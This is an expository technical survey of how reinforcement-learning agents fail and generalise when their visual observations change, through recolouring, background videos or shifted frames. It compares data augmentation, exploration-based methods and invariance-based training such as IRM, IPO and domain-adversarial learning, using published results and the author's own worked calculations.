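These results seem to contradict KAGE-Bench, where changing the agent's own appearance had the smallest effect of any axis. Greyscale images may explain part of the difference. Blüml and colleagues converted the frames to greyscale for their PPO agents, so a new colour reached the network only as a new brightness. A white boxer who turns red becomes a darker grey, possibly close to that of the floor, which could make the figure hard to see as well as unfamiliar. In KAGE-Bench, the agents received full-colour images, and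 a pink circle stood out as clearly as a teal one.

The greyscale images also complicate the comparison with people, who saw the games in colour. In the same study, about 130 volunteers practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, including *Boxing* with a red player and *Breakout* with a red paddle and ball. Everyone played the original first, so practice probably explains some of the rise, but it can't explain why people improved while agents lost nearly all their score.

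Another experiment with recoloured blocks in *Breakout* produced a different result for DQN. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and recoloured the blocks at regular points in training. PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, were unaffected, matching the PPO result above. DQN and a variant of it failed almost completely, whereas the DQN agents in the larger test scored slightly higher with red blocks.

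Beylier and colleagues link the failure to the blocks' share of the influence on each network, which by their measure was about 60% for the DQN-type networks late in training and about 20% for PPO and A2C. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little influence on any of the networks, made no measurable difference. They attribute the bias partly to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN keeps learning from. But the DQN agents that coped with red blocks belong to the same family, so the algorithm can't be the only cause. The two groups of agents came from different training code, and the new block colours may have differed too. A fair comparison would test both groups on the same recolouring.

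*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that receive a mask in place of the picture, with 1 wherever there is an object and 0 everywhere else. Because the mask contains no colour, PPO agents using it scored almost the same in *Breakout* with a red paddle and ball (256) as in the original game (259). The positions of the objects were enough to play well, so the pixel-based agents failed because of how they processed the picture.

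Moving the picture can be as harmful as recolouring it. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shifted the whole game within the video frame without cutting anything off. In *Alien*, the score of a PPO agent trained on pixels fell from 1,644 to 277. An agent given the objects' positions relative to one another scored 1,658 before the shift and 1,613 after. None of the six axes in KAGE-Bench includes such a change, but Cherepanov and colleagues list shifts of geometry and perspective among the tests they would like to add.

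## Does training on more varied observations close the gap?

Varied training usually narrows the gap but rarely closes it. In an early test, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on a single level of CoinRun and then changed only the background. Ordinary PPO agents and agents trained on randomly distorted images both succeeded in every episode with the original background. With new backgrounds, the ordinary agents succeeded in 34.6% of episodes and the others in 78.1%, so the distortion removed about two-thirds of the gap. Researchers have since found more stable ways to add variety, but they still disagree about how closely the variations must resemble the change the agent will face.

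### The case for breadth

Ordinary policies fail partly because many rules fit the training data, and more varied data should rule out more of the wrong ones. In the made-up linear rule for grey keys, for example, the agent picks up a key when 1 + wc is positive, where c is the colour number (0 for red, 5 for grey) and w is a learned weight.

| Key colours in training | Weights that fit the training data but fail on grey |
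|---|---|
| Red, green | −1 to −0.2 |
| Red, green, blue | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Red, green, blue, purple | −0.33 to −0.2 |
| Red, green, blue, purple, yellow | −0.25 to −0.2 |

The range of bad weights shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05, even though grey never appears in training. This result depends on the integer code using the same weight for every colour. In the one-hot code, seeing more colours would still leave the weights for an unseen colour untrained. Much of the disagreement about whether more varied training helps is about which of these two cases real images resemble.

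Domain randomisation adds variety by having a simulator draw the same scene with random colours, textures or lighting, so the agent trains under many observation mappings. It requires control over the simulator's graphics. Augmentation instead alters the finished images, often ones the agent has stored for reuse. It works without a simulator, but because it has only pixels to work from, it can't easily recolour the keys without also changing the walls.

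Both methods assume that the alteration doesn't change what the agent should do. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, write this condition as

Q(τ(o), a) = Q(o, a)

for every observation o, action a and alteration τ. Here Q(o, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. They expect better transfer when the set of alterations is large enough that it probably includes the change in the test.

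### Distorting the image with random weights

Lee and colleagues add a convolution layer between the image and the policy. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of a three-by-three patch of input pixels, over all three colour channels. The method redraws the layer's weights at random at every training iteration. The layer multiplies the colour inside any uniform area by a random matrix, so a red key may come out bluish in one iteration and greenish in the next, while its shape and position stay nearly the same.

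Ten per cent of the time, the layer leaves the image unchanged, because training only on distorted images can make learning too hard. The full training loss is

L = L_policy(f(o)) + 0.002 ‖h(f(o)) − h(o)‖²,

where f is the random layer and h gives the features just before the policy's output. The first term trains the policy on the distorted image. The second penalises differences between the features of the distorted and clean versions. At test time, the agent makes ten random versions of each image and averages the action probabilities they produce. Using more than ten brought little further improvement.

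Most of the benefit on CoinRun seems to come from the random layer. Without the feature-matching term, the success rate with new backgrounds was 76.7%, a difference of 1.4 points, which is well within the variation across three runs. Standard augmentations helped much less. Covering parts of the image with coloured boxes gave 41.9%, and varying brightness, contrast and saturation gave 43.1%. Converting images to greyscale gave 26.9%, no better than using no augmentation. Greyscale adds no variety, so the agent still sees only one background pattern in training.

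In a larger test, the agents trained on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes, then played 1,000 levels that used the other half. The success rate was 58.7% with the random layer, compared with 39.8% with coloured boxes. The test levels also had new layouts, so not all the remaining failures are due to the new themes. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the one-level test is still one of the cleaner demonstrations that distorting observations can help agents cope with a new appearance.

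Another experiment compared the method with domain randomisation on a simulated robot arm that lifts a block. PPO scored 59 after training with one visual style and 169 after training with 25. With the random layer and only one style, the agent scored 357. But the 25 styles were combinations of five table colours and five block colours, whereas the layer produces new distortions throughout training. The domain-randomised score also had a standard deviation of 156 over three runs, so the random layer's advantage is only about twice its standard error.

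### Gold coins, silver coins and matching keys

Random recolouring can erase information an agent needs for its task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if an agent had to collect some objects and avoid others that differed only in colour. They tested how serious this problem was by adding good gold coins and bad silver coins to CoinRun. Their agents still performed well, with both familiar and new backgrounds.

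The level layout never changed, which weakens this evidence because, as the researchers suggest, the agents could tell the coins apart by location. The test shows that the method can cope with coloured objects when there is another cue, but not that the agents could still distinguish gold from silver.

Lee and colleagues make a stronger argument about matching keys and doors. The random layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so a red key and a red door still match after distortion, while a green door almost always comes out different from both. Taking the key that matches the door therefore remains a good rule, but avoiding red keys does not, because red has no fixed appearance during training. The match is exact only inside uniform areas. At an object's edge, the layer mixes in some of the surroundings, so a small key on a dark floor and a door in a light wall may come out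 slightly different. Lee and colleagues report no experiment with keys.

They also suggest raising the share of clean images when colour matters. That would give the agent more chances to learn what each colour means but reduce the variety that helps with new backgrounds.

### Why altered images disrupt value learning

Many image-based agents learn the function Q directly and choose actions with high values. After each step they move their estimate for the current observation towards a target:

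y = r + γ max Q_target(o′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over next actions a′, and Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the network. The target relies on the network's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

Simple augmentation alters both the current and the next image, so the target changes with each random alteration. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the network correctly values the next state at 10 from the clean image, but at 6 from one altered version and 14 from another. The targets are then 9.9, 5.94 and 13.86 for the same event. The network learns from these targets and uses what it has learned to produce later ones, so the errors can compound. Hansen and colleagues also point out that when the network can't fit the altered images well, those images dominate its updates and make its estimates for clean images worse.

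Their method, SVEA, alters only the current image and computes the target from the unaltered next one. It then trains on both versions of the current image:

L = ½ (Q(o, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(τ(o), a) − y)².

In the continuous control tasks, a separate network called the actor chooses the actions. It trains only on unaltered images but shares an encoder with the Q-function, so it can benefit from what the encoder learns about altered images.

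The comparison agent was DrQ, a Q-learning method that shifts every image by a few pixels. SVEA also uses these small shifts and treats the shifted images as unaltered. Across six stronger augmentations and five tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could match SVEA's data efficiency by averaging over more altered copies, but this took about six times as long to run.

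The agents trained in one fixed setting and were then tested with either new colours or video backgrounds. The table gives average returns over the five tasks, calculated from the published results for each task. The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Change in the test | DrQ | SVEA with random convolution | SVEA with image overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 603 | 895 | 889 |
| Video background | 578 | 687 | 848 |

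An overlay blends an unrelated picture into the observation, while a convolution mainly recolours the shapes already there. Both augmentations worked equally well with new colours. With video backgrounds, the overlay improved on DrQ by 270 points and the convolution by 109. In the two tasks with a walking robot, the convolution agents did worse than DrQ. The overlay probably helped more with videos because, like a video, it adds unfamiliar shapes.

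Augmentation affected a simulated robot arm's training and test success differently. The test settings had random camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds.

| Method | Reaching, training → test | Pushing a cube, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 1.00 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.48 |

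Adding random convolution to DrQ almost eliminated the gap in the pushing task, but only because the agents no longer learned the task. In the reaching task, the gap became negative because these agents had trained only on altered images and did worse on clean ones. SVEA kept nearly all of DrQ's training success and had the best test results in both tasks, but it still failed in more than half of the pushing tests.

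### When the whole picture moves

SVEA relies on the encoder to produce the same features for clean and altered images. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen point out in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a convolutional encoder can learn to do this for colour changes but not for rotations or shifts. Its features are laid out like the image, so they move when the image moves. The actor never trains on these displaced features, so it doesn't learn how to act on them. Even with colour changes, Q may learn to give the same values for altered features, in which case the encoder remains sensitive to the changes and the actor receives features it hasn't trained on.

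Their method, SADA, gives altered images to the actor as well. Q evaluates the actor's choice using the unaltered image, so the actor gets a steady signal while it learns to handle the altered one. The targets are also computed from unaltered images. The researchers tested SADA under twelve conditions with new colours, videos, rotations and shifts, and found it more robust overall than SVEA, which largely failed on rotations and shifts. They say this weakness had gone unnoticed because most benchmarks tested only colour and lighting.

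Augmentation can greatly improve generalisation when it matches the test. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, used a simple game in which a rectangle must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. They trained on six combinations of floor height and obstacle position and tested on 1,265 others. An ordinary agent solved 36 of the test tasks, or 2.8%. An agent trained with the game screen placed at random positions inside a larger black screen solved 1,263, or 99.8%.

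In the task used by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the solution depends on the distance between the agent and the obstacle, not on where they are on the screen. Training with the whole screen shifted teaches the agent this. The shift stayed the same throughout each episode and cut nothing off, so the agent never lost the information it needed. But in the platform game of Cherepanov and colleagues, agents trained on shifted or cropped images never learned to play. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that a person had to choose the right alteration. They also tried two more general methods, which were meant to learn what to ignore without this help, but these did no better than the ordinary agent.

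### Variety from states the agent doesn't need

An agent can also get more varied data from the environments it already has. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, using a small cross-shaped world with a goal at the centre. In each of the four training environments, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour: blue, green, red or magenta.

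An efficient agent goes straight to the centre, so it sees each colour on only one arm, and colour predicts the right action as well as position does. If the agent wanders to the other arms before heading for the goal, it sees all 16 combinations of colour and arm instead of four, so colour no longer predicts the action. To the agent, reaching the same arm in another environment is like seeing a recoloured copy of the image.

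The researchers tested both kinds of agent on a white background, using 100 random seeds. The ordinary PPO agents mastered the training environments but often failed on the white background. The wandering agents learned more slowly but reached similar training performance and did much better in the test. The task was the same as in training, so the test isolates the effect of a new observation mapping.

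The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to reach the goal from wherever it ended up and learns only from this second part. It skips the exploratory steps in test episodes.

Bootstrapping is again the reason for discarding the exploratory steps. A random move can take the agent to a state it rarely visits, where it has little experience of the actions its policy would take next, so the target for that move depends on a poor estimate. Weltevrede and colleagues measured this in a grid-world of four connected rooms, using 200 training layouts, 200 test layouts and 20 seeds. They compared the learned values with the true optimal values across all the states the agent could reach in training.

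Adding random moves to a DQN agent's stored experience slightly improved its test performance but made its value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go improved both. Another method, which kept exploring throughout training, visited more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and performed worse at test time. Putting Explore-Go's exploratory steps back into its training data increased its value error and reduced its test performance.

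The pattern suggests that extra states help more when the agent also learns accurate values for them. Weltevrede and colleagues say that their results don't fully isolate this trade-off, since the methods differ in other ways. The four-room tests also changed the layout, not the appearance. Wandering can only recombine what the training environments contain. If every environment had a blue background, the agent's response to white would remain untrained however far it wandered.

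### Does the variety have to match the test?

Sufficiently varied training may work without exactly matching the test observations. Random convolution in CoinRun is evidence for this, because its strange colours did not resemble the new backgrounds. The difference in results between overlays and convolutions on video backgrounds is evidence against it.

Recent results partly support both sides. Park and colleagues compared their method, VIGOR, with earlier ones under their seven kinds of visual change, using ten seeds per method. The table gives average returns on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and on robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. DrQ-v2 is a later version of DrQ, and SRM removes random frequencies from the image.

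| Method | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

SVEA, from 2021, was within 7% of the best method on the control tasks. The robot-arm tasks were much harder. On two of them, VIGOR's return fell from 332 under easy visual changes to 237 under hard ones and 146 under extreme ones. Newer methods don't always help. Dr. G, which Ha, Kim and Kim (2025) designed for this kind of zero-shot test, scored below the general-purpose method DreamerV3 on both sets of tasks.

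VIGOR is model-based, meaning it learns to predict future features and uses the predictions to plan. An altered image can disturb the first features, and the error can grow with each predicted step. VIGOR therefore gives half of each training batch only small shifts and adds an overlay to the other half. It trains the model to predict the same future features from either kind of image. An additional loss keeps the encoder's features for the two kinds of image close together.

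Transfer depended heavily on how the method used augmentation. On two control tasks, strong augmentation of every image made transfer worse. Agents that received it reached only 48% of VIGOR's return, compared with 83% for agents that received only small shifts. On two robot-arm tasks, strong augmentation did better, with 62% compared with 47% for small shifts.

The best evidence that an exact match is unnecessary comes from replacing VIGOR's overlay with a random convolution or SRM's frequency masking. All three versions transferred well on three control tasks. Park and colleagues conclude that the method is "augmentation-agnostic", which is slightly too strong because the overlay did better than the convolution in their comparison. But the result shows that quite different alterations can prepare an agent for many of the same changes.

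Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, emphasise the choice of augmentation more. They say that methods using a single augmentation have a "generalization bias" towards the changes it covers. Their method chooses at random between convolution and overlay for each image, and they report that combining the two improves transfer considerably. This is evidence against relying on a single augmentation, but it also supports training on more varied observations, because the method adds a second kind of augmentation.

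Both positions fit the data if training on varied observations helps with similar changes but not with very different ones. Recolouring, overlays and frequency masking all leave objects where they are, and each seems to help with other changes that do the same. They help much less when the picture moves. Park and colleagues found that unseen camera rotations remained difficult for VIGOR, even though its training included small shifts. A designer can add rotations to the training, as Almuzairee and colleagues did, but has to know in advance that the camera may tilt.

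## Can a policy learn what to ignore by comparing training domains?

A policy can learn to ignore a feature by comparing training domains if the feature's link with good actions changes between them. Key colour in the coloured-key experiment is a harder case because it had no such link in either training domain. The methods below record which domain each observation came from and use the differences between domains in training. Some have done clearly better than pooled training, which mixes all the data together, though not always for the reasons their designers gave.

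### From causes to a constraint

In a causal model, an intervention changes how one variable gets its value, such as by repainting every key. Under the modularity principle, the probability of an outcome, given its direct causes, stays the same under any intervention that leaves the outcome's own mechanism alone. Sonar and colleagues apply this to the keys. The reward depends on the agent's action, its position and the position of the goal, so repainting the keys doesn't change the reward. Given the true causes of reward, the best action is the same in every domain, so a feature whose usefulness varies between domains is suspect.

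Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz turned this idea into a training objective for supervised learning in 2019 and named it invariant risk minimisation (IRM):

minimise Σ_d R_d(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R_d(w̄∘φ) over all w̄, for every training domain d.

Here φ is the encoder, w is a classifier applied to its output, and R_d is the average error in domain d. The constraint requires a single classifier to be optimal in every domain, given the encoder's output.

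A standard benchmark uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits, which the classifier sorts into two groups. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, because the designers made a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour gives the right label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. An encoder that passes on only shape satisfies the constraint. One that passes on only colour violates it, because the best classifier would be 80% confident in one training domain and 90% in the other. Passing on both also violates it, because the best way to weigh shape against colour differs between the training domains.

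The exact problem is hard to solve because it contains one optimisation inside another, so in practice IRM adds a penalty that grows when the classifier could easily be improved in some domain. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) compared this version with pooled training on the coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Pooled training reached 84.9% accuracy in training and 10.5% in the test, so it had learned to rely on colour. IRM reached 59.3% in training and 62.8% in the test, although its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs. Optimising for whichever training domain had the worse performance gave only 15.2% in the test, because colour was useful in both domains.

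### One network per domain

Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO) replaces the classifier with an action rule and the error with the return:

maximise Σ_d J(π∘φ; M_d) over φ and π,

subject to: π maximises J(π̄∘φ; M_d) over all π̄, for every training domain d.

To make this practical, Sonar and colleagues adapted a method that Ahuja and colleagues had developed for classifiers. Each domain has its own network. With red and green keys, training works as follows:

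1. The red-key network and the green-key network each give every action a score. The algorithm averages the two sets of scores and converts the averages into probabilities.
2. The averaged policy acts in rooms with red keys. PPO uses the results to update the red-key network, while the green-key network stays fixed.
3. The averaged policy, which now includes that update, acts in rooms with green keys, and PPO updates only the green-key network.
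4. The algorithm repeats these updates until training ends. In the test, the averaged policy acts without any domain label.

Averaging scores differs slightly from averaging probabilities. Suppose the red-key network scores "pick up" at 2 and "toggle" at 0, while the green-key network scores them at 0 and 1. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, which give a 0.62 probability of picking up the key. Averaging the two networks' probabilities, 0.88 and 0.27, would give 0.57.

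This procedure is a game in which each domain is a player. Each player chooses its own network, and its payoff is the averaged policy's return in its domain. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own network.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria of such a game are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose one of the n players would earn more if the average were some other rule π′. That player could replace its own part with nπ′ minus the sum of the other parts, which would make the average π′ and raise its payoff. No player can gain by such a change in equilibrium, so the average must already be the best rule for every domain. The proof requires that any sum or multiple of the functions available to the players is also available.

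The theorem describes the equilibria but doesn't guarantee that training finds one. When players take turns improving their own payoffs, their choices can cycle.

### What enforces invariance when the encoder does nothing?

IPO can update the encoder from time to time, but in the coloured-key experiment Sonar and colleagues fixed it to the identity, so each network received the raw observation. They argue that a single network can learn both to remove colour and to choose an action, because the two steps together are still a function of the raw observation. A policy that ignores colour is therefore available, but training may not find it.

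Ahuja and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, playing the game on raw inputs recovers every invariant predictor that the permitted encoders could have produced. The permitted encoders are all reversible, meaning that the input can be reconstructed from the output, so they exclude any encoder that discards colour.

In the keys example, the constraint itself doesn't exclude policies that depend on colour. If one policy can be optimal in every training domain, then a policy maximises total return exactly when it is optimal in each domain, because any shortfall in one domain lowers the total. Pooled training and IPO therefore have the same ideal solutions, which can include a policy built on the made-up linear rule that fails on grey keys. Learning the encoder would not solve this, because the objective doesn't reward discarding information that is harmless in training.

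Comparing the training domains could even support the wrong rule. The walls were grey in both, so a rule against picking up objects with high colour numbers would have been equally useful in each. Judged by invariance, that rule would look reliable.

The situation changes when the best rule differs between domains, as it does with the coloured digits. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) analyses the simplest case, with two domains, linear predictors and raw inputs. If the best weights differ between the domains, the game has no equilibrium, because each player keeps moving the combined weights towards its own optimum. The researchers cap the size of each player's weights, which creates an equilibrium.

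Suppose the best weight for a spurious feature is 0.9 in domain A and 0.4 in domain B, and each player's weight must stay between −2 and 2. A's player raises its weight until it reaches 2. B's player responds with −1.6, and the total settles at 0.4. If the best weights were 0.9 and −0.4, the players would end at 2 and −2, and the total would be 0. The capped game therefore removes a feature whose effect changes sign. If the effect changes only in size, the feature stays with the smaller of the two weights. (This calculation assumes that the feature is uncorrelated with the other inputs.)

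In a small experiment, the ideal weights were 1 for the real cause and 0 for the spurious feature.

| Method | Weight on the cause | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Game without a cap | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Game with a cap of 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Without the cap, the game gave the same answer as pooled training. Sonar and colleagues describe no such cap in IPO.

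The digit classifiers had no cap either, but the game reached 59.9% in the test with raw inputs, close to IRM's result and with a much smaller standard deviation (2.7 points). Its success depended partly on when training stopped. On a similar set of coloured clothing pictures, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the combined classifier relied heavily on colour, and about 75%, when it barely used colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they chose after looking at the accuracy curve. To do this, a designer has to know in advance that the classifier with lower training accuracy is the better one.

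The keys posed no such conflict, since a single policy earned 0.94 in both training domains. Any advantage IPO had over PPO with grey keys must therefore come from how training proceeded, which the lower learning rate and the averaging of two networks could both affect.

### A thousand distractors

IPO has stronger results on the linear control problem of Song and colleagues. Sonar and colleagues used 20 state variables and 1,000 distractor numbers, which each domain scrambled differently, and measured the control cost in a new domain with ten seeds per method. In the table, the oracle is the best possible policy with direct access to the state, and the two-layer policy is the deeper linear policy that Song and colleagues had found to generalise better.

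| Method | 2 training domains | 5 training domains | 10 training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradient descent | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooled, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO, encoder fixed | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| IPO, encoder learned | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| Oracle | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With the encoder fixed, IPO did better with three domains (a cost of 64.8) than pooled training did with ten. Learning the encoder helped with two domains but made little difference with more. IPO's advantage depended on having many distractors. With only 100 distractors and five training domains, the two-layer policy had the lowest cost, at 36.3, compared with 42.5 and 38.5 for the two versions of IPO.

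These differences are large and consistent, but again the invariance constraint can't explain them when the encoder is fixed. Each action is a weighted sum of 1,020 inputs, and each training domain puts 20 conditions on those weights. Ten domains give 200 conditions, which leaves many policies that are optimal in all ten but still depend on the distractors. By this count, it would take 51 domains to leave only the policy that ignores them.

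The updates themselves also turn out to be very similar. Let K̄ be the average of the n domains' weight matrices, C_d the cost in domain d and η the learning rate. A small gradient step for domain d changes its own matrix by −(η/n)∇C_d(K̄). After every domain has had a turn, the average has changed by about

−(η/n²) Σ_d ∇C_d(K̄).

Pooled gradient descent changes its single matrix by −η Σ_d ∇C_d(K). IPO with a fixed encoder moves in the same direction at a different speed, so with small enough steps the two methods would follow the same path if they began from the same weights.

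The domains' matrices probably didn't start from the same weights. If each matrix starts at independent random values, averaging n of them shrinks the starting weights by a factor of √n. The starting weights on the distractors can account for almost all of the cost in a new domain, as they did in the one-step version of this problem. To test this explanation, the table below lists each cost minus the oracle's 32.1.

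| Training domains (n) | Pooled excess cost | Pooled excess ÷ √n | IPO excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.6 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 57.9 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 11.6 | 11.1 |

The last two columns almost match. With five domains, the rule also holds to within about 10% for 500, 1,500 and 2,000 distractors. It fails for 100 distractors, where it predicts an excess of 6.4, whereas IPO's actual excess was 10.4.

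This calculation uses published averages and is not a finding of the paper. Sonar and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so the two paths would not match exactly. The one-step formula would also make the excess fall in proportion to n instead of √n. Still, the pattern suggests that much of IPO's advantage here comes from smaller starting weights. Running pooled gradient descent from weights divided by √n would test this directly.

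IPO's other experiment, on opening doors, varies the friction of the hinge rather than the observation mapping. At the highest friction, IPO opened 81.0% of doors and PPO 78.2%, with standard deviations above 12 points over five seeds. The methods differed more in how their agents opened the door. All five IPO agents pulled the handle with the inside of the hook, which works better on stiff hinges, but only one PPO agent did so consistently.

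### Tracing the causes of reward

Zhang and colleagues look for the causes more directly, using a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. The method takes a target variable, such as reward, and tests which sets of other variables predict it in the same way in every domain. It aims to return the smallest set that contains the target's causes, so it can drop a feature that is harmless in training, whereas IPO's objective gives no incentive to drop it.

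For an agent to choose actions, its encoder has to keep all the ancestors of reward, meaning its direct causes, their causes, and so on. In the key-and-door task, reward depends directly on the positions of the agent and the goal. An encoder that kept only these would leave out the key, but the agent's later position depends on whether the door is open, which depends on whether the agent has the key. In CartPole, reward depends directly on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future reward also requires their velocities.

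The algorithm finds the causes of reward, then the causes of those variables, and so on until no new ones appear. Zhang and colleagues prove that the full set of reward's ancestors gives a valid bisimulation in every domain, so the agent can treat states as equivalent if they agree on these variables. The proof assumes that the domains differ only in variables outside this set.

In a simple test, the state had three variables. Reward depended on the first two, and the third was a noisy copy of the second from the previous step. After training on three domains, the algorithm correctly kept the first two variables. When the researchers forced the third variable to new values, a linear predictor that used only the first two had no generalisation error, while the error of a predictor that used all three grew with the size of the change.

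This version requires a list of meaningful variables and linear relationships between them. The number of sets to test also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it can't work on pixels. For images, Zhang and colleagues train two encoders. One is shared across domains and has to predict reward and its own future features. The other can differ between domains and captures the rest of the image. Together they have to reconstruct the next image, which prevents the shared encoder from discarding too much. To remove information about the domain, they train a classifier to identify the domain from the shared features, and train the shared encoder to make the classifier fail.

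### How far can the model's error grow?

The method learns a model T that predicts the next features from the current ones. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on its average error in a new domain:

error in the new domain ≤ δ + 2LW.

Here δ is the largest expected error in the original domain, and L limits how quickly the predicted features can change with the current features. W is the Wasserstein distance between the features in the two domains, which is the smallest average distance the features of one domain must move to match the distribution in the other. With δ = 0.05, L = 2 and W = 0.1, the error is at most 0.45. If the new appearance doesn't affect the features and the agent visits the same states, W is 0 and the error is at most 0.05.

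The bound explains why stable features help, but it can't certify a policy in advance, because measuring W requires data from the new domain. Zhang and colleagues also say that the bound's conditions are hard to guarantee in practice.

A second bound concerns the value of a policy. If the learned model's reward is wrong by at most J_R and its next features by at most J_D, then its estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

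(J_R + γLJ_D) / (1 − γ),

where L now limits how quickly the value changes with the features. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of only 0.01 allows a value error of 1, which is more than the whole return in the key-and-door task. Both J_R and J_D are maximums over all observations, so the bound also depends on how well the encoder handles appearances it has never seen.

### What the block-MDP experiments found

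In three further experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on only two domains and used ten seeds. In one, a simulated cheetah ran against different background colours. The two-encoder method predicted the next state in new colours better than a model trained on pooled data or the same method trained on only one domain. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and the researchers found IRM "very brittle to tune".

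In another experiment, a network learned to imitate an expert from two camera angles and then had to predict the expert's actions from a new angle. Prediction error rose with every method, but much more slowly with the two-encoder method. This is encouraging because moving the camera changes almost the whole image. However, the researchers measured prediction errors, and small errors can add up when an agent acts on its own predictions.

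The reinforcement-learning experiment used CartPole's state variables. The researchers added noise to these variables and gave the agent an extra, spurious variable, which was a noise-free multiple of a real one. The multiplier was one in the first training domain, two in the second and three in the test domain. The agent also received a number identifying the domain. A policy could therefore do well in training by dividing the spurious variable by one or two, depending on the domain, but neither divisor was correct in the test domain. The new method had a far smaller generalisation gap than pooled training or IRM.

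CartPole fits the causal argument best because the spurious variable is useful in both domains, but in different ways. The grey-key example fits less well because key colour was no guide to what the agent should do.

### Making the domains look alike to the network

*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* uses a domain classifier without the second encoder or the reconstruction. The classifier tries to identify the background from the encoder's features. Its error signal passes back to the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make the background harder to identify. The reversed signal grows from zero to nearly full strength over half a million steps, which protects the encoder while the classifier is still poor. The encoder also learns from the agent's estimates of future reward, so it can't erase everything.

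The researchers trained agents on four still backgrounds and tested them on two others. In this test, their method beat two augmentation-based methods on all four control tasks, with three seeds each. They then tested the same agents on moving video backgrounds. In the running-cheetah task, their agent's performance fell by 23.5% in the video whose features were furthest from those in training, while the ordinary agent's fell by 74.1%. Each agent's own features determined which video was furthest, so the two figures may come from different videos.

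Hiding the domain can also remove useful information. If red keys mostly appear in small rooms and green keys in large ones, room size helps to identify the domain, so training pushes the encoder to hide room size too. Making the features look alike overall doesn't guarantee that the right states match. As in the counterexample by Agarwal and colleagues, an encoder could make two domains indistinguishable while matching every state in one to the wrong state in the other. Reward can correct such mistakes in the training domains but not in a new one.

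Deep Bisimulation for Control compares pairs of observations instead of whole domains. It trains the encoder so that the distance between the features of two observations x and y matches a bisimulation distance:

d(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γW(next x, next y),

where r_x and r_y are the rewards and W compares the distributions of what comes next. If two pictures differ only in background, their rewards and futures are the same, so the encoder should give them the same features. This needs no domain labels. But in tasks like Door Key, where nearly all rewards are zero, the distance contains little information until the agent begins to succeed.

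*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* used this method as a comparison but could not get good results with it on some tasks, even after adding random cropping. The paper also cut the method's replay buffer from one million steps to 100,000 to match the other methods, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduced policy similarity embeddings, which compare observations by differences in the best action instead of differences in reward. Two observations are close if the best policies act the same way now and at later steps. If one shows a red key two squares ahead and the other shows a green key in the same place, the best actions are the same (forward, pick up, and so on), so the distance is zero. If one key is a square further away, the best actions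 soon differ and the distance grows. The encoder learns to place similar observations together and dissimilar ones apart.

Comparing training domains works even when rewards are rare, but it requires good policies for those domains first. In the jumping game that Tachet des Combes and colleagues used, agents trained with both this method and random convolution solved more unseen tasks than agents trained with random convolution alone.

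### When the training domains can't reveal the causes

Comparing training domains cannot show whether a feature matters if it stays the same in all of them, as when the camera is always at one height. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a variable that has the same value in every training domain. An encoder that keeps this variable satisfies every requirement in training, but may fail when the variable changes in the test.

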